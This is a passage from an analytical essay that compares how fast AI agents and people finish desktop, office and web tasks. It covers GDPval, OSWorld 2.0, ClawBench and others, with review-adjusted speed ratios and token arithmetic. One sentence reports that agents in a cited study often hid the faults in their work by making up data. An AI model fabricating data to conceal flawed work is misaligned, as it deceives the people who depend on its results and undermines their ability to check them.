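In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They ran every agent on the same infrastructure and started the clock when it received its instructions. They concluded that "fast agents generate fewer tokens, not tokens faster". Claude Sonnet 5, for example, took 141 seconds per task to reach a score that GPT-6 Astra reached in 90, and wrote 3.5 times as many tokens.

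A model can write more tokens and still finish sooner. With its reasoning set to low, Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 1,598 tokens per task and took 492 seconds. On medium, it wrote 4,125 tokens and took 268 seconds, and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. On low, it wasted time on actions that didn't work, such as entering spreadsheet text through key combinations, and needed 56 steps, compared with 32.5 on medium.

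A token from a model and a token's worth of human words differ at least as much, as Epoch AI's two estimates of a working day showed. Still, reasoning models tend to write more on problems that take people longer. Agents also tended to need more steps on such tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long desktop tasks. They needed more than 300 steps for 19% of the tasks that take a skilled person under 30 minutes, and for 43% of those that take over two hours. But only 11% of the tasks that were easy for people were easy for the agents, and 44% were hard, so human time is a poor guide to how hard any single task will be for an agent.

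### GDPval with and without human checking

The best-documented timing of office work comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals in 44 occupations wrote up tasks from their own jobs and supplied the files needed to do them. For 220 of these tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task, while GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, or about 90 times as fast.

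That ratio counts only the model's own running time. Experts preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's only 39% of the time, and they took 109 minutes on average to assess it. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also calculated the time for someone who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task themselves if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

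For GPT-5, this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. Dividing 404 by 360 gives 1.12, so the 90-fold advantage shrinks to 12%. If the reviewer keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the ratio is 1.39.

| Model | Win rate | Ratio, model time only | Ratio, one attempt and review | Ratio, repeated attempts and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
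| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o had the highest raw ratio, but it is the only model that would have slowed people down. This is an example of Erdil's trade-off between speed and quality in office work.

Once review time is included, the model's speed hardly matters. If GPT-5 had finished instantly, the first ratio would have risen only from 1.12 to 1.14. Improving the quality of the model's work would help much more, and newer models would probably beat the professional more often than GPT-5 did in 2025. But even a model whose work was always better would be only 3.6 times as fast as the professional if someone still spent 109 minutes checking each result.

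These corrected ratios are probably too unfavorable to the model. They assume that a person redoes the task from scratch whenever the model's work loses, although experts most often rated GPT-5's losing work "acceptable but subpar". They also leave out the checking that a professional's work usually gets. Reviewers might get quicker with practice, and could adjust their instructions after a bad first attempt.

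Other flaws in the comparison favour the model. About 3% of its failures were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis, and the calculation leaves out the harm they could do. The instructions were also unusually complete, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers removed some of the context.

The human times are uncertain as well, because the professionals reported them from memory and other experts only reviewed them. The paper gives the average as 404 minutes in its speed analysis but as 9.5 hours in a table describing the 220 tasks. Such estimates were 24% too high in *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of work in fields such as banking, consulting and law. Experts had estimated 1.70 hours per task for a sample of 96 tasks, but others who did the tasks from scratch took 1.37 hours. If GDPval's times were also 24% too high, GPT-5's raw ratio would fall from 90 to about 73, and its ratio with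 one attempt and review from 1.12 to 1.04.

### Other tasks timed on both sides

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compares people and agents on the same tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents delivered results 88.3% faster. If this means they took 88.3% less time, they were 8.5 times as fast. But their work was worse, and they often hid its faults by making up data.

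Times for everyday errands on the web are harder to compare, because agents usually fail them. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 tasks such as buying things, booking appointments and applying for jobs. It used live websites and blocked only the final request, so that no order went through. A person had completed every task with the same recording software, but the most successful model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed only a third of them. GLM-5 reached the 30-minute limit on 69 of its 153 runs.

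Many of the failures happened because agents got stuck on systems that websites use to block automated visitors, or kept repeating the same step. These failures had little to do with how fast a model thinks.

*OSWorld-Human*, a 2025 study, found that agents took longer than people on desktop tasks, according to Aggarwal and colleagues. More recent agents are probably quicker than people at longer desktop work. GPT-6 Astra at its high reasoning setting averaged 914 seconds, or about 15 minutes, on Aggarwal and colleagues' selection of 52 tasks from *OSWorld 2.0*. Tasks in that benchmark's medium band take a skilled person 30 minutes to two hours. If Astra's average is typical of the medium band, Astra was about two to eight times as fast as a skilled person. This is a rough guess, because the average also includes easier and harder tasks.

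| Tasks | Person | Model | Ratio, before checking | Quality of the model's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work, GPT-5 (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 404 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 90 | Preferred to the professional's 39% of the time |
| Five kinds of work skill (*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*) | – | 88.3% less | 8.5 | Worse than people's |
| Long desktop tasks, GPT-6 Astra (*OSWorld 2.0*, Aggarwal and colleagues) | 30–120 minutes | about 15 minutes | 2–8 | Average score of 75%, with partial credit |

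The ratio for office work is at least 11 times the ratio for desktop tasks, probably in part because the two kinds of work slow people and models differently. An accountant preparing a report has to read, calculate, write and format, and a model can do all of that in one place. On a desktop, a person can click through menus quickly, while an agent has to stop between steps for a new screenshot and another run of the model.

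### From tokens to finishing times

The earlier formula for the time a model takes to answer can be extended to whole tasks:

time ratio = human time ÷ (generated tokens ÷ generation speed + waiting time)

Waiting time now also includes the time it takes for programs to run, web pages to load and people to reply. On the shorter desktop tasks in *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra at its low setting wrote 1,579 tokens in about 90 seconds. At 50 tokens per second, the speed Artificial Analysis gives for that setting, generation would take 32 seconds, which leaves 58 seconds of waiting. Doubling the generation speed would make the agent only about 1.2 times as fast.

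The model's behavior can also affect waiting time. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut the computer's response time from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, Astra's total time rose from 89.5 seconds to 99, because it now received screenshots before a window had opened and had to request more.

The formula needs the number of tokens the model generates, which people easily confuse with the number it uses. In 2026, forum estimates of the tokens needed for eight hours of human work fell from about 140 million to about 10 million after one company's figures for its use of AI agents came out. The company spent very roughly $7 to $30 on Claude Opus 4.7 for each eight hours of analysts' work, such as building financial models, which is 7 to 30 million tokens at an average price of about $1 per million.

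If a model generated all 10 million tokens in one stream at 100 per second, it would need 28 hours, making it less than a third as fast as the person. But the low average price suggests that few of the tokens were output, because Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. When the company used Anthropic's programming tool, there were about 300 input tokens for each output token. An agent resends the conversation to the model at every step, and the provider stores text it has already processed and charges only $0.50 per million tokens to reuse it. More than 90% of the company's input was reused text. With 270 reused tokens, 30 new ones and one output token, the average price is $1.03 per million tokens, close to what the company paid.

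The table shows how much the model's time depends on the share of tokens it generates. The figures are based on a model that generates 100 tokens per second and processes new input at 10,000 tokens per second, with 90% of the input being stored text that takes no time to process.

| Share of the 10 million tokens that the model generates | Generating | Processing new input | Total | Ratio to an eight-hour day |
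|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.8 hours | none | 27.8 hours | 0.3 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.8 hours | 1.5 minutes | 2.8 hours | 2.9 |
| 1 in 301 | 5.5 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 7.2 minutes | 67 |

The last row is probably closest to how agents work, although its 300-to-one ratio comes from programming, and other work may need more output. As a check, *ClawBench* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 5.47 million tokens per task, with runs limited to 30 minutes. That is at least 3,000 tokens per second, far more than any leading model generates in one stream, so nearly all of the tokens must have been input.

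Even a ratio of 67 is an upper estimate, because the only waiting it includes is prefill. If the agent also spent an hour waiting for programs and web pages during the day's work, the ratio would fall to about 7. Doubling the generation speed would then raise the ratio by only about 4%.

The estimate of 10 million is shaky because it comes from a few tasks that the company found worth giving to a model, and these are likely to be the easy ones. Work that requires judgement or a lot of background knowledge could take many times as many tokens per human day.

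### Tasks the model fails

A model has a finishing time only for the tasks it finishes, and these tend to be the easier ones. In GDPval, models won most often on tasks that take people less than two hours, and less often as the tasks got longer. So it is misleading to divide the average human time for all tasks by the model's time on the ones it finished.

Failures can also take longer than successes. *BIABench* (2026) tested six agents on analyzing biological images, and the poorest runs took a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 for the good ones. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed a web task in *ClawBench*, it typically used its browser tools 120 times, compared with 64 when it succeeded.

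On any one task in *BIABench*, slow runs scored about as well as fast ones, so longer runs probably scored worse overall because hard tasks take longer and fail more often. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which gave nine agents open research problems from 15 papers, has a similar result. Two agents with median run times of 19.5 and 13.9 hours scored among the lowest, but for any one agent, time spent had no clear relation to score.

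Suppose there are ten tasks, five that take a person one hour each and five that take five hours each. A model completes each short task in 6 minutes and fails each long one after 12 minutes. It is 10 times as fast as the person on the tasks it completes. Dividing the average human time of three hours by 6 minutes would give 30, which is wrong because that average includes the tasks the model failed. If a person then does the five failed tasks, all ten take 26.5 hours, compared with 30 hours for a person working alone, so using the model is about 1.1 times as fast. Half an hour of checking per task would raise the total to 31.5 hours, which is longer than the person would take alone.
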